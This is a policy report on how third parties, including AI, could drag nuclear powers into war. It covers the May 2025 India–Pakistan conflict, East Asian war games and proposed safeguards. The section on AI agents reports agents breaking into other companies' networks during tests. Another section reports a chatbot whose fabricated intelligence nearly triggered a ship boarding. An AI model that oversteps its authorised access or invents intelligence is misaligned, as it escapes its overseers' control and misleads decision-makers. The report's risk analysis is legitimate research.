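On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-held Kashmir, singling out Hindu men. The Resistance Front, which India considers a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack, but a few days later it withdrew the claim and said hackers had posted it. Nobody has produced good evidence of a hack, but the group's excuse shows how the possibility of forgery can cast doubt on a claim of responsibility.

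India blamed Pakistan. *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, notes that India released little evidence connecting Pakistan to the group, but most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants. CSIS's *What Led to the Recent Crisis Between India and Pakistan?* reports that Pakistan called the evidence insufficient at the UN Security Council and asked for an independent investigation.

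Prior belief mattered more than technical proof in these crises. The leader in the earlier example of a sabotaged satellite needed more evidence before retaliating, but a leader who is already 90% sure of the rival's guilt would not. An instigator who wants India to blame Pakistan for an attack in Kashmir may therefore not need to forge any evidence.

India waited 15 days before striking, which gave it time to investigate. It had waited 12 days in 2019. Short missile flight times did not influence either decision. But once the fighting started, each side had to interpret the other's actions within hours.

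| Time in May 2025 | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May, early morning | Struck nine sites that it linked to militants | Shot down several Indian aircraft |
| Night of 7–8 May | Fired at incoming drones | Apparently sent drones towards northern and western India, but denied it |
| 8 May, morning | Attacked air defences with drones and said it had disabled a radar in Lahore | Reported drone attacks or interceptions at 11 sites |
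| Night of 8–9 May | Sent armed drones against four air-defence sites | Apparently sent more drones |
| Night of 9–10 May | Struck at least 11 military sites, including Nur Khan air base | Fired ballistic missiles and larger attack drones at Indian bases |
| 10 May, afternoon | Agreed to a ceasefire | Agreed to a ceasefire |

India avoided Pakistani military targets on the first day and described its strikes as non-escalatory. But two of the targets were in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, where India had not struck so deeply since the war of 1971. Clary finds evidence that Pakistan shot down as many as four Indian aircraft in response. Both governments could have claimed success at that point, but Pakistani leaders apparently thought the loss of the aircraft would not deter India from striking again.

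### Drones and the problem of whose turn it was

India and Pakistan fought their first drone war over the next two nights. India reported attacks on 15 places the first night and several hundred drones in all. Indian newspapers later described many of the drones as poor quality. These may have served to clutter radar and reveal the positions of air defences.

Pakistan denied sending any drones until the last night of the conflict, so when India attacked Pakistani radars on 8 May in what it called a proportionate response, the Pakistani public saw the strikes as unprovoked. The military's spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Even Pakistanis who doubted the denial could regard strikes on Lahore and Karachi, the country's two largest cities, as an excessive reply to raids on small Indian cities. A year later, Dawn's *Drone warfare escalates Pakistan-India conflict* (2026) still presented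 India's actions on the second day as a serious provocation.

One of the two opponents caused this misunderstanding, but an outsider could have exploited it. For two nights India retaliated for drones that Pakistan said it had not sent. The evidence strongly suggests that Pakistan did send them, but if a militant group had added a few drones of its own, India could hardly have told them apart in the dark. Pakistan would have truthfully denied sending the militants' drones, in the same terms it used to deny sending its own.

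The confusion increased on the last night. At about 1:45 am on 10 May, Pakistan's military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles that landed in its own territory. Clary finds no evidence for this. Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for launching its own missiles, or it may have misread signs of an approaching Indian attack. About 45 minutes later, India struck Nur Khan, an air base close to the capital and just over a kilometre from the offices that manage Pakistan's nuclear forces.

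India seems to have meant the strike as a warning about what it could reach. According to Indian media reports of intercepted messages, Pakistani officers worried that India would attack their command system next. If those reports are accurate, the strike came close to causing inadvertent escalation. Clary thinks neither side could have known by then whose turn it was to retaliate. Either could have found a reason to continue, but both chose to stop.

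### The part AI played in the fighting

The Indian general's statement about 23 linked applications remains the most specific official account of AI in the conflict. India has not published data outsiders could use to check how much the applications contributed. No one has published evidence that an AI system in either country chose to escalate or recommended a nuclear alert.

Automation was used in air defence. The Indian army's Akashteer network combines radar data and assigns incoming targets to guns and missiles, which does not require machine learning. India also used Israeli Harpy and Harop drones, which home in on radar signals. The Harpy can choose which radar to attack without an operator, but its design is more than 30 years old. Pakistani officers credited their success on 7 May to a better picture of the electronic battlefield, and some outside observers think Pakistan had connected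 its ground radars and aircraft more closely, but neither explanation requires AI.

Effective air defence probably made the conflict less dangerous. India stopped most of the drones and apparently many of the ballistic missiles, so its leaders had little damage to avenge. AI that improves such defences could have the same effect in future crises. The attacks on Pakistani radars were more worrying, since they may also have weakened Pakistan's early warning.

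Fabricated media spread widely. In the best-known deepfake, Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit that Pakistan had lost two jets. It drew about 700,000 views on X, and several Indian news outlets treated it as genuine. But many false reports did not need AI. Indian television channels falsely reported that Islamabad had fallen and Karachi had been attacked, and social media users reposted old footage from other wars. When CNN asked Asif, who was again Pakistan's defence minister, for proof that Pakistan had shot down Indian jets, he cited social media posts.

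There is no public evidence that either military acted on a deepfake. Both could follow events through their own radars and pilots, and the Chaudhry video concerned losses that Pakistan's air force could count itself. False reports could still have affected decisions indirectly, by raising public expectations of victory or adding to officers' fears. An Indian journalist reported that a Pakistani officer telephoned India on 10 May about an imminent attack on the port of Karachi, after Indian channels had falsely reported one. The subject is the only connection between the call and the false reports, and India's navy was enough reason for the officer to worry without them.

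The Kirana Hills rumour shows that discrediting a video does not establish what happened. Social media users claimed that India had hit a nuclear storage site there and caused a radiation leak. Fact-checkers traced one of the videos to 2015, and the Indian air force denied striking the hills. The videos were poor evidence and the radiation story was false, but Chauhan's later account of a stray munition suggests that an Indian weapon did land in the hills.

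### What China did

China's most visible contribution was equipment. The conflict was the first combat use of China's J-10 fighter, PL-15 air-to-air missile and HQ-9 air-defence system, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025). The commission, which advises the US Congress, concluded that China used the conflict to test and advertise its weapons, but that calling it a proxy war might overstate China's role as an instigator.

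The claim that China supplied Pakistan with live intelligence began with Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, India's deputy army chief, in July 2025. He said that during talks between senior officers of the two armies, the Pakistani side mentioned a particular Indian weapon that was ready to fire and asked India to pull it back. The Week reported that Singh took this as proof of "live inputs" from China. If his account is accurate, Pakistan knew something about Indian preparations, but it might have learned it from its own sensors, commercial satellite images or spies.

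Pakistan's army chief called the allegation "factually incorrect", according to Asia News Network's *Pakistan army chief dismisses 'factually incorrect' claims of external input*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said she was not familiar with the specifics, which Metro Vaartha's *Gen. Singh's 'live-lab' jibe* interpreted as playing the matter down. Arab News' *China helped Pakistan with 'live inputs' in conflict with India* (2025) noted that India had earlier said it saw no visible Chinese support.

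Even if Singh was right, Pakistan used the outside intelligence to ask India to stand down a weapon, which does not fit the usual fear that such intelligence makes a weaker state more aggressive. The same information could have led Pakistan to strike the weapon first, so the effect of a third party's intelligence depends on whether the recipient can talk to its opponent.

In May 2026, Chinese state television interviewed engineers from AVIC, the state company that makes the J-10, who had worked in Pakistan during the fighting with India. Choi and Zhang, in *China confirms it helped Pakistan's air force during war with India*, describe this as China's first confirmation of on-site technical support. The engineers' presence is evidence that China helped keep Pakistan's Chinese-made aircraft flying, but it does not confirm that China passed on targeting data. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #21* (2026)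 suggests that such support is becoming part of how China exports weapons. If an Indian strike had killed Chinese engineers, China would have had a direct grievance against India during the conflict.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has dropped its claim that China used AI images in a disinformation campaign against India's Rafale jets. According to the original passage, as quoted by ThePrint, French intelligence had found that China used fake accounts to spread AI and video-game images of debris from the jets. The commission's *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) replaces this with a statement that China circulated mislabelled photographs and video-game clips, and no longer attributes the finding to French intelligence. It also changes the aircraft China wanted to sell from the J-35 to the J-10.

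The correction removes what looked like official evidence of a nuclear-armed third party using AI fakes in an India–Pakistan conflict.

### How the fighting stopped

On 8 May the US vice-president, JD Vance, called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day American officials received alarming intelligence. At about 9:30 pm Indian time, before the heaviest strikes began, Vance telephoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation.

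American officials have not said what alarmed them. Clary thinks they may have seen Pakistan preparing to launch conventional ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear forces. If Pakistan changed its nuclear readiness partly to get American attention, it was using the catalytic posture that Narang described, and the posture worked as intended.

Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, spoke to Pakistan's army chief the following morning and offered to help start talks. At about 7:30 am Pakistani time, news came that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled. The announcement may have been a signal to Washington, and leaders may have withdrawn it once a ceasefire seemed possible.

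Pakistan's director-general of military operations tried to reach his Indian counterpart on the hotline between the two armies at 9:15 am, Indian time, but did not get through. The two officers spoke at 1:15 pm and agreed on a ceasefire at 3:30 pm. President Trump announced it about two hours later and said the United States had mediated. India denies this. An Indian source told India Today that there was "no role for a third party", according to Business Today's *There's no role for a third party* (2025). India also says that Pakistan made the first approach, which Pakistan disputes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*.

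China later claimed credit as well. In December 2025 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, listed the conflict among those China had mediated, as reported in The Wire's *After Trump, China Claims Credit for Ending India-Pakistan Clashes*. Pakistan's foreign ministry endorsed the claim, and India rejected it.

The American and Indian accounts conflict less than they appear to. The two armies settled the ceasefire directly, but American officials probably helped persuade Pakistan to seek it and conveyed Pakistan's willingness to India. India has a political reason to describe only the direct talks, because it has long opposed outside involvement in the Kashmir dispute, and Trump has an equally clear reason to emphasise the American role.

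An intermediary can also introduce errors. Rubio announced that the two governments would discuss a broad set of issues at a neutral site, and India quickly denied agreeing to this. Clary suggests that Rubio may also have presented the ceasefire to Pakistan as an Indian proposal. These ambiguities helped end the fighting, but they also show that neither government could verify much of what the other had said. Someone able to forge messages in such a channel would have had an easier task than someone trying to fake a missile attack.

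### Tensions since the ceasefire

India said in May 2025 that it would treat future terrorist attacks as acts of war. That November, a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than a dozen people. The government called it a terrorist attack but did not strike Pakistan. This restraint was important because any militant group can test such a public threat by staging an attack.

*A 'frozen conflict'* (Salah Uddin, Kaifee and Martyr, 2026) described persistent tensions between India and Pakistan a year after the May 2025 fighting. In October 2026, Pakistan condemned remarks by India's defence minister as a threat of aggression and warned that it would respond forcefully to any attack (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan condemns Indian defence minister's remarks threatening military aggression*, 2026). A 2026 survey of nuclear risks by Perry World House lists the May 2025 conflict but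 no later fighting between the two countries.

The next crisis may involve more outsiders. Pakistan signed a mutual defence agreement with Saudi Arabia in September 2025. Chauhan has warned that Pakistan's new pacts could make it overconfident (Rana, 2026, *Pak pacts may fuel 'overconfidence'*). In November 2026 an Indian intelligence official noted a lull in militant violence in Kashmir. *Pakistan Army's domestic troubles may push it into a misadventure against India* (Nanjappa, 2026) also quotes an official who expects Pakistan's army to seek a confrontation to distract the public. These predictions come from one side of the rivalry, but they matter because officials who expect a staged provocation are likely to see one in the next attack, whoever carries it out.

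### How much the crises can prove

Militants have repeatedly started India–Pakistan crises, and the United States has repeatedly helped to end them. None of the six crises since 1998 (1999, 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025) led to nuclear use, and there is no evidence that AI caused nuclear escalation in any of them. This record rules out only very high risks. If each crisis had carried a 10% risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding nuclear war in all six would have been 53%. With a 39% risk each, it would still have been about 5%. The crises also differed too much for a precise estimate of the risk.

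These crises provide even less evidence about AI. Only the 2025 crisis came after convincing fakes had become easy to make, and both Pakistan, which used Chinese weapons, and India, which said it used 23 AI applications, stopped fighting after four days. Clary also expects these crises to become more severe, partly because each side buys new weapons to make up for its failures in the last one.

The hoax call is the best indication that AI could help a future impostor more by interfering with verification than by making the impersonation more convincing. Zardari's staff believed Sheikh, and the plot failed later, when Rice called the real minister. A future impostor could, for example, use AI to send matching false reports to Washington, Delhi and Islamabad, so that each government's attempt to check the story seemed to confirm it.

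## Evidence from East Asia

In East Asia, the most likely third parties are governments rather than militant groups. The region's nuclear powers have not recently fought one another as India and Pakistan did in May 2025, so much of the evidence comes from older crises and war games. The best-known recent scare involving AI happened in the Middle East, where American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship.

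### The Guardian Tiger exercises

The Guardian Tiger exercises are the war games that deal most directly with the problem. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran them with support from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They followed an Atlantic Council study which argued that planners could no longer treat a war with China and a war with North Korea separately (Atlantic Council, 2023). Players act as governments and commanders, respond to a scenario, and then learn from the organisers what happened next.

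| | Guardian Tiger I | Guardian Tiger II | Guardian Tiger III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the scenario | 2030 | 2030 | 2032 |
| Starting point | North Korea attacks South Korean forces | China tries to seize Taiwan | A war in which North Korea makes limited nuclear attacks |
| Players | More than 60 across I and II | More than 60 across I and II | More than 100, from seven countries |
| Turns | Three, plus two in an alternative version | Four | Four |

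The Atlantic Council's *A rising nuclear double-threat in East Asia* explains that the American players in Guardian Tiger I and II sat in three groups, representing the White House's national security staff, the Pentagon with its regional commands, and the US forces in Korea. A control team played American allies and the leaders of North Korea and China. The players had considerable freedom, and those acting for North Korea made moves the organisers had not expected.

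The organisers chose conditions likely to produce simultaneous crises and a risk of limited nuclear use, so North Korea's use of nuclear weapons in the games is poor evidence of how likely such use is in reality. The games are more useful for showing how one government's move might change another's choices, although the people playing the North Korean and Chinese leaders could only guess how the real ones would act. Both wars also began with an open attack, without a forged signal or an AI error, so anything the games suggest about AI is an inference.

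Guardian Tiger III focused on how the United States and its allies would cope with a deliberately limited North Korean nuclear attack. In *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia*, Garlauskas, Park and Imai (2026) conclude that a nuclear-armed state losing a war with the United States is more likely to launch such an attack than to accept defeat. They based their assessment of the North Korean threat largely on earlier work, much of it led by the project's principal investigator, so the exercise did not independently test that assessment.

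A war game about Taiwan at the Center for Strategic and International Studies offers some separate support. Players felt the most pressure to use nuclear weapons when the Chinese teams faced defeat, according to the Taipei Times (2024). If this is right, a third party is most dangerous when it turns a stalemate into a defeat for a nuclear power.

### How an ally could start a wider war

An ally may suffer an attack before its protector does, and it may not trust the protector to respond. In Guardian Tiger I, North Korea attacked South Korean ships, aircraft and marine bases, and then used chemical weapons against two military sites. The South Korean players grew worried about American restraint and acted alone, firing missiles at a North Korean launch site and artillery at a divisional headquarters. In the next turn, North Korea set off a small nuclear weapon at sea, ostensibly aimed at a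 South Korean destroyer.

The organisers then replayed the crisis with a new American headquarters for Northeast Asia, which gave the US players different options and more time to consider them. This time the United States supported South Korea's operations with intelligence and long-range fire. North Korea suffered military setbacks and fired a nuclear missile at the naval base at Chinhae, on South Korea's south-east coast. Closer coordination between the allies did not prevent a nuclear attack, which suggests that South Korea's independent strikes were not the main cause in the original version, though two runs are too few to be sure.

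South Korea came close to such a decision in November 2010, when North Korean artillery killed four people on Yeonpyeong island. Robert Gates, then the US defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that South Korea's original plans for retaliation, which included air strikes, were disproportionately aggressive. American officials telephoned their South Korean counterparts for several days, and South Korea ultimately limited itself to returning artillery fire. The episode supports both sides of the argument, because South Korea wanted to go further than the United States did but was held back by it.

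A leader may also want a crisis for domestic reasons. In November 2025 a South Korean special prosecutor charged the former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, over drone flights to Pyongyang in October 2024. The prosecutor alleged that Yoon had hoped to provoke North Korea and use its reaction to justify martial law. If the charge is true, the head of an allied government tried to provoke a nuclear-armed state without wanting a nuclear war. The case would then be a better example of a reckless instigator than most of Johnson's fictional ones, although North Korea did not attack.

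Individuals and companies can now cause similar incidents. In January 2026 North Korea again accused South Korea of sending drones, and a South Korean civilian told a broadcaster that he had flown them to measure radiation near a uranium plant. The Lowy Institute's *The trigger for Asia's next war* describes an incident, apparently outside any military command, involving a craft made by Seasats, a small American defence manufacturer. Armed forces have long assumed that a government ordered any such mission, because only governments could afford the equipment. As the equipment becomes cheaper, that assumption will be wrong more often.

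Taiwan could in theory draw the United States into a war by declaring independence or by firing on Chinese forces. American governments have restrained it before. In 1962, when Taiwan's ruler Chiang Kai-shek wanted American support for an invasion of the mainland, the Kennedy administration told Chinese diplomats that it would not back one. In 2003 President Bush publicly criticised Taiwan's president while standing beside the Chinese premier. Taiwan also has a strong reason to be cautious, because the fighting would take place on and around the island. A war that began as in Guardian Tiger II, with a Chinese ultimatum and invasion, would not be catalytic, because Taiwan would be the target.

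### The dispute between China and Japan

Japan's dispute with China since late 2025 is the best current example of an ally that could draw in the United States. On 7 November 2025 Sanae Takaichi, Japan's new prime minister, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Under Japanese law, such a situation would allow Japan to use force alongside the United States even if nobody had attacked Japan. China demanded a retraction, advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood.

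Japan said that fighters from a Chinese aircraft carrier pointed their radars at Japanese aircraft near Okinawa on 6 December. Pilots can use such radars to aim missiles, so the other pilot cannot tell whether an attack will follow. China replied that the Japanese aircraft had disrupted its training, and it released a recording of a radio exchange to show that it had announced the exercise. Japan answered that the message had left out essential details. The dispute was still causing friction on 31 July 2026, when Japan angered China by launching a National Intelligence Bureau.

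This was arguably a route to war, because a single missile launch could have killed a Japanese pilot and obliged the United States to decide whether its defence treaty applied. China and Japan had also taken public positions from which they could not easily retreat. However, nobody fired, and China mostly used economic pressure. The American press reported that President Trump had privately advised Takaichi not to provoke China over Taiwan, but Japan's government denied it.

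When two governments dispute what happened in the air, the public and the governments' allies depend on radio recordings that one side has chosen to release. An outsider could use AI to forge a recording in which a Chinese pilot announces an attack. Japan's air force could compare it with its own tapes, but American politicians might react before it finished checking.

### North Korea during a war over Taiwan

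A war over Taiwan would give North Korea an opportunity, because the United States would need its ships, aircraft and munitions elsewhere. In the Guardian Tiger II exercise, the Chinese landing faltered and secured only one beachhead. China fired missiles at American air bases in Okinawa and western Japan, and Japan struck back. North Korea demanded that South Korea expel American troops and raised its military readiness to an unprecedented level. The United States considered moving munitions from its stocks in South Korea to the fighting around Taiwan, but South Korea insisted that they stay.

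The Atlantic Council's *The United States and its allies must be ready* (2025) concludes that if the United States were fighting either China or North Korea, it might be unable to deter the other from starting a second war. The report does not expect the two governments to trust each other enough by 2030 to plan a joint campaign, but either could still act opportunistically or react to moves it saw as threats. According to the report, geography adds to the danger because longer-range sensors and weapons make it harder to confine the fighting to one area.

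North Korea acted in this way in January 1968, when the United States was fighting in Vietnam. Its commandos tried to kill South Korea's president, and two days later its navy seized an American intelligence ship, the USS *Pueblo*. American leaders did not want a second war in Asia, so they restrained South Korea and negotiated for 11 months to free the crew. North Korea benefited from American distraction, but it stopped well short of an invasion, and the United States accepted a humiliation.

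North Korea seems more likely to follow that precedent than to launch a full attack on South Korea, which would put its own leadership at risk. In Guardian Tiger II, too, North Korea began with threats. This route would widen an existing US–China war rather than start one, so it is catalytic only in Kahn's broader sense. It could still make nuclear use more likely if a second front brought American forces close to defeat, or if the United States struck North Korea in ways that alarmed China.

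AI makes it easier to see when American forces are leaving. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that MizarVision, a private Chinese company that uses AI to analyse satellite images and tracking data, says it can follow the transport of American medium-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific in real time. The company does not name its customers and did not answer the newspaper's questions, so its claim may be partly advertising. Anthropic has reported that an actor linked to Iran used its Claude models to build a system for tracking US naval forces from public data. A government with few satellites, such as North Korea's, could use similar tools.

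Better information might not make North Korea more cautious. It might see missiles being withdrawn from South Korea and conclude that it had an opportunity, or see aircraft arriving in Japan to defend Taiwan and think they were there to attack Pyongyang. A third party could strengthen either impression with a few altered images.

Analysts disagree about how the United States should prepare for simultaneous wars in the region. *The US Can't Fight Two Wars in East Asia*, a commentary in The Defense Post, argues that the United States should concentrate on one conflict and give its allies more flexible roles. This would suit its limited resources, but if it declared another conflict its priority, North Korea might see a chance to attack. Visible preparations for two wars, however, could convince North Korea that it was about to be attacked.

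### When North Korea forces China to choose

China does not want a hostile army on its border, and North Korea can exploit this. In Guardian Tiger I, China sent ground, air and naval forces into North Korea, with North Korea's permission, to limit what American and South Korean forces could do. In the alternative version, North Korea attacked Chinhae without warning China because it expected the Chinese forces on its territory to deter the United States from nuclear retaliation.

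North Korea used China, a patron that had already stepped in, as cover for its own escalation, which reverses the catalytic posture that Narang described. China would then have had to accept American strikes near its troops, withdraw those troops under fire, or join the war.

China faced a similar choice in 1950. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's first leader, invaded the South with Soviet approval, but the war turned against him. When American-led forces advanced towards the Chinese border that autumn, China felt compelled to join the war its smaller neighbour had started, and it fought the United States for almost three years. Of the two, only the United States had nuclear weapons at the time.

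The best counter-argument is that both great powers now have more reason to stop escalating. In the game, China carried out cyberattacks but kept its forces out of combat, even after the attack on Chinhae. The United States and South Korea answered with a large conventional strike and then negotiated, partly to avoid a war with China. Global Security Review's *A Nuclear Umbrella in Peril* interprets the outcome less favourably, because Kim Jong Un stayed in power and could claim a political victory. Allies that saw the outcome the same way might doubt American protection and act alone next time.

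The American players also did not know who had ordered the attack. North Korea's leader had approved it, but the country had announced, mainly as a threat, that it might let lower commanders use tactical nuclear weapons. Its 2022 law on automatic retaliation might also suggest that they could. The American players had earlier tried to discourage such commanders by sending messages to members of the North Korean elite through the country's mobile phone network, which the government quickly shut down. AI could make such messages more convincing, but North Korean officers might take them for the start of an attack on their command system, and other states could send them too.

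### Russia's treaty with North Korea

In June 2024 Russia and North Korea signed a treaty in which each promised military help if the other came under armed attack. North Korea has since sent thousands of soldiers to fight Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region. Russia therefore owes North Korea a favour, and its government may feel that it has to honour the treaty to keep other partners. If American missiles hit North Korea while Russian technicians or aircrew were there, the United States could find itself in a conflict with Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal.

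Something like this happened in the Korean War, when Soviet pilots based in China secretly fought American aircraft in jet fighters with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials learned of it but kept quiet because they feared the public would demand a wider war. Both governments preferred keeping the secret to fighting openly, which is an argument against this route. Stalin also refused to send ground troops and left that task to China.

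Such a deception would be harder to keep secret today, when many governments and private analysts can intercept signals and examine satellite images. AI makes this analysis faster. Exposure might deter Russia from intervening covertly, but it would also stop American leaders from pretending not to notice.

Russia could also influence a crisis through information. North Korea might depend on Russia to tell it what American forces were doing, much as Pakistan might depend on China, and a mistaken or dishonest warning could lead North Korea to strike first. This route currently has the least evidence behind it. There is no public evidence that Russia has given such a warning, and the organisers of Guardian Tiger I and II left Russia out because its relationship with North Korea was changing so quickly.

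### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September, citing four anonymous people familiar with it. Newspapers in several countries repeated the account without adding sources of their own.

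The analyst worked for a special operations command and had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst asked a chatbot about the intelligence. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report that looked like any other, and it circulated within the military.

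Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found that it came from a chatbot and stopped the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government system.

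Officials neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the command in Hawaii that distributed the report, did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request from the news agency AFP. Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official declined to discuss the case but said the military rigorously verified all its intelligence. China's government had not commented at that point.

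Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that their letter relied on public reports and did not independently establish what had happened. The senators wrote of a "potential" AI hallucination, meaning a false statement that a language model invents.

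Other evidence makes the account plausible. The head of the US Air Force's special operations command told Congress in May 2026 that his troops had used AI during the war with Iran to convert top secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds (Manila Bulletin, *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution*, 2026). The Pentagon office responsible for supervising such uses had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026).

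One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war", but an earlier incident gives some reason to doubt that. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but neither side fired. A forced boarding in 2026 would have been more dangerous than the 1993 inspection, which China had accepted, particularly if someone on the ship had resisted. Even so, a fight on one ship would have led to war only after several further decisions.

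If the boarding had gone ahead and led to fighting, the escalation would have been accidental, not catalytic. The United States and China were the only states in the potential clash, and an analyst working for the United States made the error. No outsider is known to have planted the information or wanted the result. The chatbot did not act as a third party either, since it answered a question and people made every later decision. The scare also arose from the war with Iran, not from a dispute in East Asia.

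Because the chatbot mixed public information with secret intercepts, a third party who posted a false shipping record might be able to influence a report that commanders would treat as secret intelligence, without having to break into a military network. The report's standard format would hide where the claim came from, so an officer who received it would have less reason to check.

Having time helped the officials catch the error. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 670 km in a day, so the military could have delayed the boarding without losing the ship. Officers who received a false report of an approaching missile would have had only minutes to check it.

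Some of the Chinese reaction was conciliatory. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), Shen Yi of Fudan University argued that China and the US should work together to stop technical failures from becoming security crises. The article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper, a few days before President Xi was due to visit Washington, so it may reflect China's diplomatic aims as well as Shen's own opinion.

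### AI agents that enter foreign networks

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, could become a third party without anyone planning it. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their software had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during routine internal tests. According to Biddle, OpenAI's software entered a rival company's servers to complete a task that OpenAI's engineers had set. He compares the incidents to a guided missile veering off course during a test.

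Suppose an American company's agent entered a Chinese military network in the same way. Chinese investigators could correctly trace the intrusion to the company's computers in the United States but wrongly conclude that the US government had ordered it. Unlike in the deceptions Johnson imagined, all the technical evidence would be genuine.

American and Chinese experts, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, consider a similar problem in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that the experts fear an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Leaders might then have only minutes to judge whether the other government was responsible. Sisson points out that the system might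 have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or come under someone else's control.

Jiang adds a scenario that starts without an attack. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. If both systems belong to governments, this is accidental escalation between two states. It becomes catalytic if a hacker or a company's agent caused the suspicious activity. Both experts want safeguards to help governments tell accidents from attacks.

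The disclosures support only the first part of this scenario. They show that agents can enter outside networks without being told to, but the victims were companies, and the agents had no military purpose. Armed forces usually keep their nuclear command systems separate from the public internet, so an agent would be more likely to reach a supplier, telephone company or satellite operator that also serves the armed forces. The victim might have trouble judging the agent's purpose.

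A cyber intrusion also does not by itself force leaders to decide within minutes. Unlike a missile, it has no known time of impact, and a government can disconnect the affected computers and investigate. Leaders would feel rushed mainly if warning or command systems failed during a crisis, when they might mistake the failure for the start of a nuclear strike. China's growing ability to launch missiles on warning makes a failure at such a time more dangerous than it used to be.

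Close ties between AI companies and governments would make a denial harder to believe. A January 2026 Pentagon strategy aims to put leading American AI models "directly in the hands" of three million military and civilian staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. If Chinese investigators found traces of a commercial American model in a military network, they could not tell from the model alone whether a company had lost control of it or an officer had used it.

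Accidents would also make an intrusion weaker evidence that a government ordered it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the US government had ordered 19 of every 20 intrusions that China traced to American computers. If runaway agents then caused five more for every 20, the government would be responsible for 19 of every 25, or 76% instead of 95%. Chinese leaders would have better reason to wait before retaliating. As with forged evidence, though, a guilty government could use the same doubt to deny responsibility.

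## Hotlines, agreements and proposed safeguards

A plot to set two nuclear powers against each other with a false signal can fail at four steps. Someone may recognise the signal as false, the victim may realise that its rival did not send it, leaders may wait before they respond, or the wrongly accused state may hold back its own response. Asian governments have agreed on several confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and notices of missile tests, to reduce the risk of misunderstandings between two states. These measures do not prevent an outsider from sending a false signal, so they help mainly at the later steps.

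| Measure | Parties | Step it could interrupt | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on attacking nuclear facilities (1988) | India, Pakistan | Hurried reply | Leaves out missile bases and command posts |
| Military hotline (1971) | India, Pakistan | Misattribution, counter-reply | Either side can refuse to talk, or lie |
| Missile-test notice (2005) | India, Pakistan | False signal, if a test looks like an attack | Leaves out cruise missiles |
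| Nuclear accidents agreement (2007) | India, Pakistan | Misattribution | Leaves out conventional weapons |
| Border commanders' hotlines | China, India | Misattribution of a border clash | Do not deal with nuclear forces |
| Military hotlines and talks | United States, China | Misattribution, counter-reply | China has left calls unanswered |
| Statement on human control (2024) | United States, China | Hurried reply by a machine | Does not protect the human's information |

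### What India and Pakistan have agreed

In December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of the facilities' locations every January since 1992, including in 2026, less than eight months after the fighting of May 2025. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment plants and stores of nuclear material. It does not mention missile bases or command posts, so India's strike on the Nur Khan air base did not break it. The lists are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Pakistan's includes the Kirana Hills, where the stray Indian munition came down.

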